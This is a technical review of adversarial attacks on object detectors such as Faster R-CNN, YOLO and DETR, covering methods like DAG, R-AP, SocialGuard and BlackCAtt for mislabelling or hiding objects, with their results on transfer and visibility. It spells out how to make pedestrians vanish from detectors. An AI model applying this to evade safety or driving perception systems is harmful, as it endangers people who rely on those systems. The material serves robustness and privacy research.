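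Distorted boxes can do a lot of damage. Suppose a square anchor 128 pixels wide fits an object exactly, and the attack raises all four offsets from 0 to 1. The box's centre moves 128 pixels right and 128 down, and the box grows to 348 pixels on each side. Its IoU with the object drops to 0.10. The second stage then receives a region in which the object fills a tenth of the area, in one corner. It may classify the region as background and miss the object, or recognise the object but draw an inaccurate box around it.

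Li and colleagues combine perturbations from five backbones and show two resulting errors. One detector misses a person, and another identifies an object correctly but distorts its box. Both count as failures in mAP, but only the missed detection would help someone trying to avoid an alert.

### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, attacked the second stage instead. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), changes the class that the detector assigns to each proposal and has no loss term for the boxes.

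For each photo, the program draws a random rearrangement of the class list in which no class keeps its place. "Person" might become "sofa", and "dog" might become "train". Every proposal n then has a true label l_n and a false label l′_n, and the loss adds up the gaps between their scores:

$$L=\sum_n\left[f_{l_n}-f_{l'_n}\right]$$

The f are the class scores before softmax, the step that converts them into probabilities adding up to 1. A probability close to 1 hardly responds to a small change in the photo, whereas the raw scores do not level off in this way. One round goes as follows:

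1. The second stage classifies all proposals on the current version of the photo.
2. The program picks out the active targets, meaning the proposals for which the true label still has the highest score.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss for the active targets only.
4. It scales the gradient so that the largest change to any colour value is 0.5 brightness levels, and moves the photo by that amount in the direction that lowers the loss.

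The program stops when no active targets remain, or after 150 rounds. Leaving out proposals that are already misclassified saves computation and directs each step at those still classified correctly. If a later step restores a proposal's true label, the proposal becomes active again. The scaling keeps the attack from stalling near the end, since even a single remaining proposal with a tiny gradient still gets a step of half a level.

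On average, DAG needed 41 rounds with VGG-16 and 47 with ZF, and it failed to converge on fewer than 1% of the photos.

### Why new proposals can undo the attack

Fooling every proposal on the list may not be enough, because the RPN may propose slightly different boxes when the detector runs on the altered photo. DAG did not target these new boxes, so the second stage may classify them correctly. Even if DAG fooled 20 proposals for a pedestrian, one correctly classified new box would be enough for the detector to find the pedestrian.

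Xie and colleagues dealt with this by attacking many more boxes than the detector normally uses. While computing the perturbation, they raised the RPN's NMS threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 in the attacker's copy of the model only, which increased the number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per photo. Two squares 128 pixels wide, one shifted sideways, have an IoU of 0.7 when they are 23 pixels apart and 0.9 when they are 7 pixels apart, so the higher threshold lets NMS keep boxes that are much closer together. Any new proposal is then likely to lie within a few pixels of one that DAG has already caused the detector to misclassify, and it will usually be misclassified in the same way.

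The program keeps the proposals from the dense list that have an IoU above 0.1 with a true object and give that object's class a confidence above 0.1. Accuracy after the attack fell steadily as Xie and colleagues raised the NMS threshold, which supports their explanation, but the attack also took more rounds.

*ShapeShifter* (2018), a paper on attacking stop signs, describes another approach to the same problem. The program reruns the RPN at every step and treats the resulting proposals as fixed until the next step.

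Xie and colleagues tested DAG on the 4,952 test photos of PASCAL VOC 2007. As a control, they added each perturbation to its photo with the rows and columns shuffled, which keeps the values but destroys the pattern.

| Backbone and training data | Clean mAP | After DAG | After shuffled DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZF, VOC 2007 | 58.70% | 3.61% | 58.33% |
| ZF, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07% | 1.95% | 60.94% |
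| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 69.14% | 5.92% | 68.68% |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07% | 3.36% | 71.97% |

For VGG-16 trained on VOC 2007, the perturbation lowered the detector's score by 63 points. In the control, the same values in a different order lowered it by less than half a point. The damage therefore comes from how the changes are arranged, not from their size.

The networks with more training data also lost more accuracy. Xie and colleagues conclude that such networks are often more sensitive to the attack, but two pairs of models are weak evidence for that.

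### Background as the false label

With a random false label, the detector will usually still return a box, just with the wrong name on it. To make the pedestrian vanish, the attacker needs a different target, and DAG's formula already allows for one. The 21 classes that the second stage chooses among on PASCAL VOC include background. If every proposal on an object has "background" as its false label, the loss becomes

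$$L_{bg}=\sum_n\left[f_{l_n}-f_{background}\right]$$

and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. The detector doesn't return boxes labelled "background", so an attack that changes labels has become a vanishing attack.

Suppose the second stage has only three classes, and a proposal has raw scores of 5 for person, 2 for dog and 1 for background. Softmax turns these into a 94% probability of a person. If the false label is "dog", DAG might change the scores to 3, 4 and 1, and the detector would report a dog with 71% confidence. If the false label is "background", the scores might become 3, 2 and 4, which gives 67% for background, 24% for person and 9% for dog.

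DAG would stop at this point because "person" no longer has the highest score. With a detection threshold of 0.6, the detector would no longer report the pedestrian. With a threshold of 0.20, it would still return a person box, because it keeps every object class above the threshold, not just the highest-scoring one. If background has the highest probability, no other class can exceed 0.5, so DAG's stopping rule is good enough for thresholds of 0.5 or more. For a lower threshold, the attack would have to continue until every object class was below it.

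The results in the table come from random labels, so they do not measure vanishing. Some objects probably vanished anyway, because rearranging all 21 classes gives exactly one object class per photo the false label "background". Errors in the shared features can also have side effects that the loss does not target. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018) shows five photos altered with DAG. Faster R-CNN finds nothing in two of them and assigns wrong labels in the other three.

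In recent work, Görnhardt and colleagues still run mislabelling and vanishing as separate attacks on Faster R-CNN, and their method for spotting altered images responds differently to each.

### SocialGuard and the class boundary

SocialGuard, the photo protection method by Xue and colleagues, also attacks the second stage. To hide everything, it rotates through absent classes. For chosen objects the procedure is simpler. The user names a class to protect and a false class y, and the program minimises

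$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(F_j(x'),\,y\big)$$

where F_j(x′) is the second stage's output for proposal j on the altered photo x′, m is the number of proposals, and ℓ is the classification loss with y as the right answer. Each step moves the features of the proposals closer to the boundary with class y. The program stops once the protected class scores below the threshold everywhere.

The detector misidentified the chosen objects in 96.5% of COCO photos and 99.4% of PASCAL VOC photos. By box count, it still identified 2.23% of the chosen objects correctly on COCO and 0.18% on PASCAL VOC. Elephants were among the easiest to disguise, with only 0.26% still identified correctly. A limit of 3 brightness levels per round achieved nearly the full effect, and larger limits mainly made the photo look worse.

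As written, the formula averages over all proposals, not only those on the chosen objects. If a user wants to disguise a handbag as a vase, the program also pushes the dog and the car in the photo towards "vase". The dog and the car may keep their labels if the program stops early enough, but the loss has no term that preserves them. The mislabelling attack by Chow and colleagues is more selective because its target includes the correct labels of the other objects.

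Hiding every object took far more change to the image than disguising chosen objects. This is presumably in part because a disguised object only has to cross one decision boundary, while a hidden one has to score low on all 80 object classes. "Background" is the only class that would meet this requirement directly, and targeting it, as the DAG variant above does, might well take less change. SocialGuard never targets it, and Xue and colleagues tested only the rotation of absent classes.

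SocialGuard's results also bear on the problem of new proposals. Its published algorithm collects proposals only once, from the original photo, and does not add a dense set of extra boxes. The detector still returned no box in nearly all of the altered photos, so new proposals rarely brought an object back. However, SocialGuard changes the photo much more than DAG does, which may make it less vulnerable to new proposals than an attack with a fainter perturbation.

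### Flooding the output through NMS

NMS is a less natural target for anyone who wants to hide. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, found a way to stop it from deleting duplicate boxes. Their loss for each box i of an attacked class is

$$(c_i-1)^2+\left(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\right)^2$$

with c_i for the confidence of the box, w_i and h_i for its width and height, and W and H for those of the photo. The first term raises the confidence towards 1, and the second shrinks the box. NMS with a threshold of 0.7 normally deletes one of two 128-pixel boxes that are 16 pixels apart. If the attack shrinks both to 12 pixels, they no longer overlap, and NMS keeps both.

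The detector then reports many small, densely packed boxes. On YOLOv3, up to 99.9% of the boxes were false, and mAP fell to 0 for all but the weakest versions of the attack. A softer form of NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, did not help. Computing the attack took about 22 minutes per photo on one graphics card.

Here mAP is low because a flood of boxes destroys precision. This is nearly the opposite of a vanishing attack, which, as Chow and colleagues point out, destroys recall because the detector no longer finds the objects. The flood might overwhelm a program that counts people, but any operator would see that something is wrong.

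Wang and colleagues tested the one-stage detectors YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet. YOLOv3 has 10,647 raw boxes that can survive NMS. The original Faster R-CNN passes only 300 proposals to its second stage, so the attack would probably flood the output with fewer boxes, and it would have to get past NMS twice.

### How damage spreads through the shared features

Because the two stages share a feature map, an attack on one can hardly avoid affecting the other. *DetectorDetective* (Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive tool that makes this visible by showing a Faster R-CNN's internal maps for an ordinary photo and an altered version side by side. The model has a feature pyramid with five levels, from P2 for fine detail to P6 for large objects. The paper describes three cases.

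The first example is a photo of a kite in the sky. The P2 features respond only at the kite in the original photo, but all over the sky in the altered one. The RPN's objectness map also responds all over the sky in the altered photo, and the detector reports several objects that aren't there. The error is already present in the backbone and passes through both stages.

In the second photo, the detector still labels a train correctly but puts the box in the wrong place. The P2 features of the two versions look much alike, and clear differences appear only at the coarser levels. In the P6 map of box offsets, the active area is tilted instead of following the horizontal rails. This resembles the damage that R-AP's shape loss is meant to cause.

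In the third case, the detector labels a bear as a dog, but the box stays in place. The P6 objectness map hardly changes, so the RPN still finds a large object in the middle of the photo. However, the P2 map responds more weakly to the bear's nose and lower face, so the attack also affects the RPN, even though the error looks like a pure second-stage failure.

These are three selected photos, and none shows a vanishing attack. The maps show only where activity changed, and a change in one map may not have caused the final error. Still, the maps fit the suspicion that Stealth, R-AP and DAG succeed partly because they damage parts of the detector outside the stage their loss targets.

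An attacker can also target the shared features directly. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* introduced the Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), which trains a separate network to generate perturbations. The training loss includes the DAG loss and a term that pushes the backbone's feature map towards a random pattern, with the most weight on regions the RPN scores highly. In five example photos, Faster R-CNN detected no objects after this attack. The paper attributes this to the RPN, which could no longer produce usable proposals from the corrupted features.

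### What each point of attack gains and costs

Chow and colleagues ran four of these attacks on the same Faster R-CNN, which had an mAP of 67.37% on clean PASCAL VOC images. One was their own method, TOG, in the form that maximises the detector's whole training loss. The times in the table include 0.14 seconds for the detection itself. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and is 1 if they are identical.

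| Attack | What the loss acts on | mAP after the attack | Time per photo | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UEA | Shared features and class scores | 18.07% | 0.17 s | 0.652 |
| R-AP | RPN | 4.78% | 4.04 s | 0.994 |
| DAG | Class scores of the second stage | 3.56% | 7.99 s | 0.999 |
| TOG | Whole training loss | 2.64% | 1.68 s | 0.862 |

R-AP and DAG attack different stages, yet their results differ by little more than a point. The choice of stage hardly seems to matter for a white-box attacker who only wants to ruin the detector's accuracy. However, the attacks also differ in step size and number of rounds (TOG took 10, while R-AP and DAG took more than 30), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stage. A controlled test would keep the step rule and the limit on the change to the image the same and replace only the loss.

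DAG took about twice as long as R-AP, probably because the second stage has to process thousands of proposals in every round. UEA is by far the fastest because its network, once trained, generates a perturbation in a single pass. Its result is weaker partly because the network produces images of 300 by 300 pixels, which Chow and colleagues had to enlarge to 600 by 600. When the detector ran at 300 by 300, UEA reduced mAP from 65.33% to 3.86%.

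Resizing weakens the fainter perturbations even more. When perturbations made for 600-pixel images were tested on a detector running at 700 pixels, mAP was 53.21% with R-AP and 30.96% with DAG, but only 6.84% with TOG. R-AP and DAG thus trade robustness for high similarity scores, and a platform that rescales uploads would undo much of their effect even if the rescaling was not meant as a defense.

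For an attacker who wants objects to vanish, control over the outcome matters more than mAP, and the two stages differ in how much control they offer. An attack on the RPN needs no list of classes, and one objective covers every object in the photo. But the attacker cannot tell from objectness scores alone whether an object will vanish, because the RPN selects proposals by rank and the second stage may still recognise an object in a badly placed box. In the second stage, the program can check directly whether it has succeeded, because the detector compares that stage's class scores with its threshold. The drawbacks are the larger number of proposals and the risk that new ones appear. A second-stage loss with background as the false label, and a stopping rule tied to a low threshold, seems best suited to making objects vanish. Li and colleagues note that an attacker can also combine R-AP with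 DAG, and some physical patterns target both stages.

UEA, R-AP and DAG all depend on an RPN, so they cannot be computed directly on a detector without one. TOG avoids this restriction by using only the general parts of the training loss. The restriction matters more with newer detectors. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) reports that existing attacks work poorly against transformer detectors, which now clearly outperform Faster R-CNN. Its method learns which regions of the image are most vulnerable, and Xu and colleagues note that it works on both transformer and convolutional detectors. Two-stage detectors are still used as targets. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) presents a vanishing attack on Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. The attack applies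 one perturbation to many video frames instead of computing a new one for each.

The largest drawback of every attack in the table is that the attacker needs the model's weights to compute the perturbation or to train the network that generates it. *Out-of-the-box* calls access to a detector's hidden layers "a generous, and unnatural, attack model". Its method needs only the boxes and labels that the detector returns. It searches for the pixels on which a detection depends. Changing such pixels outside the box often makes the box disappear in one-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors.

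## How small the change can be and how far it carries to other detectors

To protect a shared photo, a perturbation must be faint and work against an unknown detector. White-box attacks can ruin a detector's output with changes smaller than one brightness level, and some perturbations badly disrupt detectors whose weights the attacker never used, but it is much harder for one perturbation to do both.

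### Converting decibels into brightness levels

Rearranging the PSNR formula gives a typical (root mean square) change of $255\cdot 10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20}$ levels per colour value. The table lists this change for attacks from the earlier sections.

| Perturbation | PSNR | Typical change, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| DAG, VGG-16 trained on VOC 2007 | 61 dB | 0.2 |
| Four DAG perturbations added together | 53 dB | 0.6 |
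| Stealth, example image | 43.49 dB | 1.7 |
| R-AP, lowest value the program allows | 30 dB | 8 |
| SocialGuard, hiding every object | 27.16 dB | 11 |

The DAG rows are converted from a different measure, the root mean square length of the change to a pixel's three colour values, which Xie and colleagues report on a scale from 0 to 1. For VGG-16 it averages 0.0015, or 0.22 levels per colour value.

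An ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole levels, so if the original values are whole numbers, saving the photo erases every change smaller than half a level. With a typical change of 0.22 levels, at most a fifth of the values can have moved by half a level or more. The DAG algorithm clips values to the range from 0 to 255 but doesn't round them. Its results therefore show how little change the network needs, not how much of that change would survive in a shared file.

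PSNR also ignores image content, although noise of 8 levels is visible as grain in a clear sky and hard to spot in foliage. Li and colleagues compute PSNR for R-AP only on luminance, a weighted sum of red, green and blue, so it also misses changes of colour. Raising red by 10 levels and lowering green by 5.1, for example, leaves luminance unchanged, so this PSNR would be infinite even though the colour has shifted. With independent noise in the three channels, luminance PSNR is about 3.5 dB higher than full-colour PSNR. A reported 30 dB can then correspond to 26.5 dB in full colour, or noise of 12 levels instead of 8.

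### Concentrating the change

The simplest way to make a perturbation less visible is to allow less of it, at the price of a weaker attack. Cilloni, Walter and Fleming (2022), in *Focused Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a way to get more out of the same budget. They noticed that nearly all of a detector's output is irrelevant to what it finally reports. For one example photo, the one-stage detector RetinaNet produced 8 million class scores, of which 99.98% were 0.05 or lower. Their attack ignores these and adds up only the scores above a threshold t:

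$$FA=\sum_i\sum_j \max(0,\;y_{ij}-t)$$

Here y_ij is the score of class j at location i. The program takes the gradient of this sum and changes the photo by a fixed amount per pixel, as in the sign method. (The published update rule adds the step. To lower the scores, which is the stated aim, one has to subtract it.)

On PASCAL VOC 2007, five steps of the focused attack reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 77.8% to 5.6% at a PSNR of 30 dB. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack with several clipped steps, reduced it only to 38.8% at 28 dB, and the single-step sign method reduced it to 43.1% at 21 dB. The focused attack therefore lowered mAP more than either method while changing the images less.

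Cilloni and colleagues' comparison with DAG is less reliable. They list DAG at 31 dB, while the measurements by Xie and colleagues imply 56 to 61 dB, depending on the model. The size of the change differs by a factor of roughly 20 to 30, so the two figures are very unlikely to describe the same setup.

The focused attack also changes the background, because each step alters every pixel that has a non-zero gradient. The sign of the change tends to flip between steps there, so the changes partly cancel. If the signs were random, five steps would leave 37.5% of the maximum change on average. The measured mean change per pixel was only 10% smaller than with the ordinary sign-based attacks.

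Once every score is below t, the sum and its gradient are zero, so the attack stops. As with DAG's stopping rule, this can be too early for a detector with a confidence threshold below t. On SSD, few scores exceeded 0.5 even before the attack, so it often had no gradient to follow, and Cilloni and colleagues lowered t to 0.1.

### Setting distortion against success

A fixed perturbation budget can change easy photos more than necessary and may be too small for hard ones. A multi-objective attack instead treats minimizing visibility and maximizing damage as separate goals. It keeps each perturbation unless another is both less visible and more damaging, and the attacker chooses from those that remain.

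Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, use a simpler rule. In each round, their program runs the detector, computes the gradient of the whole training loss and adds a multiple of it to the photo, but only inside the boxes the detector currently returns. It stops when the distortion reaches a chosen level or when enough objects have gone undetected. Pixels outside the boxes don't change, which the focused attack doesn't guarantee, but the method may leave a noisy rectangle with a visible edge.

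Pham and colleagues reject PSNR because it corresponds poorly to human vision, and measure distortion with the correlation between the two images instead:

$$D=1-\frac{\sum_k (I_k-\bar I)(I'_k-\bar I')}{\sqrt{\sum_k (I_k-\bar I)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (I'_k-\bar I')^2}}$$

I_k and I′_k are the values of the original and the altered image, and the bars mark their averages. This is not obviously an improvement, because D can miss changes that anyone would see. If someone halves the contrast of a photo or brightens all of it by 40 levels, the correlation stays at 1 and D is zero, as long as no value hits the end of the scale.

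Small values of D can also mean large changes. Suppose the noise is unrelated to the photo's content, and the photo's own values have a standard deviation of 60 levels. A D of 0.01 then corresponds to a typical change of 8.5 levels, and a D of 0.10 to 29 levels, or a PSNR of about 19 dB. Pham and colleagues report a success rate above 80% on YOLOv8 models when they set the distortion to 10%. On these assumptions, that much noise would be obvious to any viewer, and it would be stronger still inside the boxes, since it is all confined there. The test also used a confidence threshold of 0.75, which makes success easier.

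### Changing something other than the object

An attacker can also leave the pedestrian's pixels unchanged and alter a parked car nearby. This approach is called intent obfuscation because anyone who found the altered pixels would suspect that the car was the target. It can work because the features at the pedestrian's position also depend on the surrounding pixels, though with a VGG-16 backbone the car would have to be fairly close.

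The experiments with BlackCAtt in *Out-of-the-box* give an idea of how much detectors rely on an object's surroundings. The attack first looks for a small set of pixels that is enough for a detection. It covers parts of the photo with a neutral value, checks whether the detection survives, and ranks the pixels by how much the detection depends on them. It then adds pixels in order of rank until they produce the detection with the rest of the photo covered. This set extended beyond the object's box in 62% of the photos tested with YOLO, and the shares for Faster R-CNN and the transformer detector RT-DETR were at least as high.

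But a detector that relies on pixels outside the box does not necessarily fail without them. A single simple edit, such as blur or noise, to the part of the pixel set outside the box removed the YOLO detection in only 3.3% of cases, compared with 7.8% for the same edits inside the box. The successful edits outside the box were smaller, at about 950 pixels against 3,000. For RT-DETR, both rates were at or below 0.1%. These edits did not follow a gradient, and a white-box attack restricted to the same area would presumably do better. Still, changing only the surroundings seems to be an unreliable way to remove a detection.

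### Why perturbations transfer and why they weaken

Let s_A and s_B be the scores that two detectors give the same pedestrian, and let g_A and g_B be the gradients of these scores with respect to the pixels. An attacker who has only detector A takes a step of length ε in the direction that lowers s_A fastest. If both scores respond roughly linearly to small changes, they change by

$$\Delta s_A\approx-\varepsilon\,\lVert g_A\rVert,\qquad \Delta s_B\approx-\varepsilon\,\lVert g_B\rVert\cos\theta$$

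where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients point the same way, the step works on B as well as a step computed on B itself. If they are at right angles, B's score doesn't move.

Xie and colleagues suggest that perturbations transfer between networks because the networks share basic properties such as local linearity. To explain why the effect weakens, they assume that different architectures produce roughly "orthogonal" perturbations, meaning that a perturbation for one architecture barely affects the output of another. They tested this assumption indirectly. If perturbations for two networks hardly interfere with each other, their sum should fool both networks. The sum of a ZF and a VGG-16 perturbation reduced the mAP of the ZF detector to 3.98% and that of the VGG-16 detector to 7.00%, nearly as low as each perturbation alone on its own network.

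### Transfer between two-stage detectors

The table shows how well DAG and R-AP perturbations worked on networks other than the ones used to compute them. R-FCN is another two-stage detector with an RPN. The years identify the PASCAL VOC photos used for training.

| Attack | Computed on | Tested on | Clean mAP | mAP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | ZF, 2007 | ZF, 2007 and 2012 | 61.07% | 22.15% |
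| DAG | VGG-16, 2007 | VGG-16, 2007 and 2012 | 72.07% | 48.05% |
| DAG | ZF, 2007 | VGG-16, 2007 | 69.14% | 66.01% |
| DAG | Segmentation network with VGG-16 | VGG-16, 2007 | 68.88% | 56.33% |
| DAG | Sum of ZF and VGG-16, 2007 and 2012 | R-FCN with ResNet-101 | 78.06% | 67.25% |
| R-AP | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 59.5% | 47.9% |
| R-AP | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 59.5% | 50.0% |
| R-AP | MobileNet | ResNet-50 | 59.5% | 56.7% |
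| R-AP | Half the sum of five backbones | R-FCN | 60.1% | 47.0% |

DAG perturbations transfer well between networks of the same architecture, even if the training photos differ. Xie and colleagues transferred them between two ZF networks whose training sets shared no photos, and mAP still fell from 56.03% to 25.40%. The perturbations hardly transferred between ZF and VGG-16.

The segmentation row is the clearest evidence that, for DAG, sharing a backbone mattered far more than sharing the whole detection procedure. The segmentation network labels every pixel with a class and has no proposals, anchors or boxes, but its perturbation lowered the VGG-16 detector's mAP by 12.6 points. On the same photos, a perturbation from a complete Faster R-CNN with a ZF backbone lowered it by 2.3 points.

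R-AP follows this pattern less closely. Its VGG-16 perturbation hurt the ResNet-50 detector slightly more than its ResNet-101 perturbation did, although ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same design. R-AP also transferred between backbones better than DAG. Li and colleagues attribute this to the RPN, which all these detectors share. The RPN may be part of the reason, but R-AP perturbations are also larger than those of DAG, and a larger change should do more damage to any detector. Size may also help explain why the Stealth algorithm transferred well between ZF and VGG-16, where DAG failed, since the typical change in its example image was several times that of DAG.

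The standard way to make perturbations work on more detectors is to add them together, and the combined effect is surprisingly close to linear. On R-FCN, the five R-AP perturbations separately lowered mAP by 5.6, 2.6, 6.4, 8.1 and 5.7 points. Li and colleagues added them up and halved the sum to limit the distortion. If the effect were exactly linear, the loss would be half the total of the separate losses, or 14.2 points. The measured loss was 13.1. If the five perturbations are equally long and point in unrelated directions, the halved sum is only 12% longer than one of them.

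The combined perturbation affected more networks but was weaker against any one of them. The VGG-16 detector's mAP was 37.5% under the combined perturbation, compared with 5.1% under its own at full strength. For DAG, Xie and colleagues did not halve the sum, and the two-network combination lowered R-FCN's mAP by 10.8 points, somewhat more than the 8.7 points from its parts. Shuffling that sum, as in the earlier DAG control, left mAP at 77.71%.

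### Transfer between Faster R-CNN and newer detectors

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, computed perturbations on four versions of DETR and tested them on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. They report a transfer rate, which is the drop in AP on the target divided by the drop on the source:

$$TR=\frac{AP^{\,target}_{clean}-AP^{\,target}_{attacked}}{AP^{\,source}_{clean}-AP^{\,source}_{attacked}}$$

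On COCO, PGD transferred from one DETR version to another at rates of 94% to 109%. The three standard attacks transferred to Faster R-CNN at rates of 51% to 71%. An attack that Nazeri and colleagues designed around DETR's intermediate layers reached only 43.5%, as one would expect from a perturbation fitted so closely to one architecture.

They call the transfer to Faster R-CNN limited, but half the damage of a strong attack is still a lot. They also conclude that the single-step sign method transfers best, perhaps because one step depends less on the details of DETR's gradients. This is true of the ratio and misleading about the damage. With DETR-R50 as the source:

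- **Sign method.** It cost DETR 12.7 points of AP. At a transfer rate of 66.9%, Faster R-CNN lost about 8.5 points.
- **PGD.** It cost DETR 32.5 points. At a rate of 54.8%, Faster R-CNN lost about 17.8.
- **Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error.** It cost DETR 31.5 points. At a rate of 66.7%, Faster R-CNN lost about 21.

An attacker would choose one of the last two. The ratio is also misleading on the driving dataset KITTI, where rates ranged from 72% to 106%. In the case with the highest rate, DETR's AP started at 35.2% and fell by half. Faster R-CNN lost slightly more points, but it started at 55.3%, so it lost only about a third of its AP.

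All four versions of DETR extract their features with a ResNet before the transformer processes them, so some of the transfer may come from this shared component. Nazeri and colleagues tested only transfer from DETR to Faster R-CNN. In the opposite direction, *Corrupting Attention* found that perturbations computed on substitutes did DETR little harm.

Pham and colleagues tested both directions, with several versions of YOLOv8, RetinaNet and a detector built on the Swin Transformer. The table gives mAP on COCO, in percent. Faster R-CNN scored 27.90 on the clean photos.

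| Other detector | Faster R-CNN under its perturbations | The other detector under Faster R-CNN's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (smallest) | 13.57 | 25.04 → 3.86 |
| YOLOv8x (largest) | 5.32 | 40.02 → 13.96 |
| RetinaNet | 2.10 | 22.90 → 0.60 |
| Swin Transformer | 11.30 | 32.47 → 12.70 |

Attacks transferred best between RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. RetinaNet has no proposal stage, but both models used a ResNet-50 backbone in these tests, which agrees with the DAG results.

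The paper's headline success rate for this pairing of YOLOv8x and Faster R-CNN is 80.44%. This is the relative fall in mAP, from 27.20 to 5.32, at a confidence threshold of 0.50, so it reflects misplaced and mislabelled boxes as well as vanished objects. (The clean value differs slightly from the 27.90 in the other comparison.) The paper attributes the figure to photos from PASCAL VOC, but the numbers match the COCO results. On VOC, the same perturbations cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 46.13 to 0.41, a fall of 99%.

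Pham and colleagues compare the 80.44% with 16.32% for DAG. The DAG figure comes from R-FCN, with different photos and a typical change of well under one level, so the comparison can't show which method transfers better when the changes are equally visible.

### Querying the target instead of guessing

An attacker who can run the target detector doesn't have to rely on transfer, even without access to its internals. For example, BlackCAtt, the attack from *Out-of-the-box*, finds the pixels that a detection depends on, adds noise to them in various patterns and strengths, and checks each time whether the box is still there.

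Under the same cap on perceptual distortion, the best variant removed 32.7% of the YOLO detections, noise around the edge of the box removed about 10%, and noise spread over the whole photo removed 0.3%. The distortion measure was LPIPS, which compares two images using neural network features and is supposed to match human judgement better than pixel differences do.

If the attacker can also see the detector's confidence scores, stronger searches are possible. Square Attack, which makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, altered about 99% of the values in a photo and removed 27.7% of the detections. When restricted to the pixels BlackCAtt selects, it altered about 7% of the values and removed 24.0% of the detections. Finding those pixels takes about 2,125 extra runs of the detector per photo.

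Another existing method, Sparse-RS, changed 0.5% of the values and removed 76.9% of the detections. Judging from the reported L2 distance, those values must have changed by around 150 levels on average, which is closer to scattered bright specks than to an invisible perturbation. The PSNR would still be about 28 dB, similar to that of SocialGuard's even haze.

RT-DETR was the hardest of the three detectors to fool overall. The removal rates come from photos with exactly one detection. In a small test on 200 photos with several detections, which are more like a street scene, the best removal rate was 5% with a limit on the L2 distance and 16% with a limit on the number of changed pixels. The method also requires running the target detector thousands of times, which someone uploading photos to a platform can't do.

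### Why some people are harder to hide

Attacks on the same detector need a few steps for one photo and hundreds for another. Xu and colleagues asked whether one can tell in advance which photos will be difficult. For a person with confidence s and a detector with threshold τ, they define the margin g = log s − log τ, which reaches zero when the detection disappears. They then estimate how far the photo has to move, in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, until that happens:

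$$\text{distance}=\frac{2g}{b+\sqrt{b^2-2\kappa g}}$$

Here b is the slope of the margin in that direction, and κ is the margin's curvature, which is positive if the slope flattens along the way and negative if it steepens. For a person detected with a confidence of 0.8, a threshold of 0.25 and a slope of 1, the margin is log 3.2 = 1.16, and without curvature the distance is also 1.16. The distance grows to 1.50 if κ = 0.3 and shrinks to 1.01 if κ = −0.3.

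A person is therefore hard to hide if the detector is very confident, if its confidence responds weakly to the pixels, or if the response fades as the attack proceeds. A lower confidence threshold also makes the person harder to hide. In the example, lowering it from 0.25 to 0.05 raises the margin from 1.16 to 2.77. Pham and colleagues found that a lower threshold required more distortion for the same success rate.

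The estimate needs one gradient and one further derivative, without running an attack. Xu and colleagues compared it with the number of steps that real attacks took on YOLOv8s. With PGD, the rank correlation (1 if both put the photos in the same order) was 0.975 on the driving photos of BDD100K and 0.922 on EventPed, a pedestrian dataset that includes night scenes and partly hidden people. With TOG, whose loss acts on objectness, it was 0.607 on BDD100K and somewhat higher on EventPed. Mostly the same photos were hard for both attacks. Among the hardest fifth for one attack, 71% on BDD100K and 80% on EventPed were also in the hardest fifth for the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. Much of the difficulty therefore depends on how this detector responds to a given photo rather than on the choice of attack.

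TOG's weaker result may come partly from neighbouring boxes that survive NMS after the attack suppresses the best one, because an estimate based on a single box misses them. In two examples from Pham and colleagues, the attack needed 90 rounds when the objects were apart and about 580 when an orange lay inside a person's box. The problem could well be worse for Faster R-CNN, which produces many overlapping proposals for each object, but Xu and colleagues did not test any two-stage detectors.

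The definition of success is also lenient. An attack on a photo succeeds once the detector stops detecting one person, so the estimate applies to whoever is easiest to hide. Hiding a whole group means also hiding the people who are harder to hide.

The changes were tiny, with an L2 norm of at most 2.0. For a 640 by 640 pixel photo with values from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of half a brightness level. With full access to the detector, hiding even a difficult pedestrian from it depends mostly on computing time.

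### What reach costs in visibility

Without access to the target's gradient, an attacker has to use a substitute's, and the step length needed depends on the angle θ between the two. If cos θ is 0.2, a step computed on the substitute has to be five times as long to lower the target's score as much as a step computed on the target. This reduces PSNR by 14 dB, for example from 43 dB, where the perturbation would have been invisible, to 29 dB, where people may notice it in smooth areas.

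Combining perturbations from several substitute networks can strengthen the attack on an unknown detector without making the change larger. The sum of five equally long perturbations in unrelated directions, scaled back to the length of one, should have about 2.2 times the average effect of a single one, a gain of 7 dB. The gain is smaller if the five networks resemble each other and differ from the target in the same way.

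A larger substitute model also seems to improve transfer. In tests by Pham and colleagues, perturbations from YOLOv8x did far more damage to Faster R-CNN than those from YOLOv8n. They suggest that larger models produce perturbations that affect features shared by many networks. But larger models were also harder to fool and needed more noise. In their example photo of a bear, the correlation with the original was 0.9996 after the attack on YOLOv8n and 0.9436 after the attack on YOLOv8x. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 levels, as assumed earlier, the typical change grew from under 2 levels to about 21. Some of the better transfer may therefore come from the added noise, and only a comparison at equal distortion could separate its effect from that of model size.

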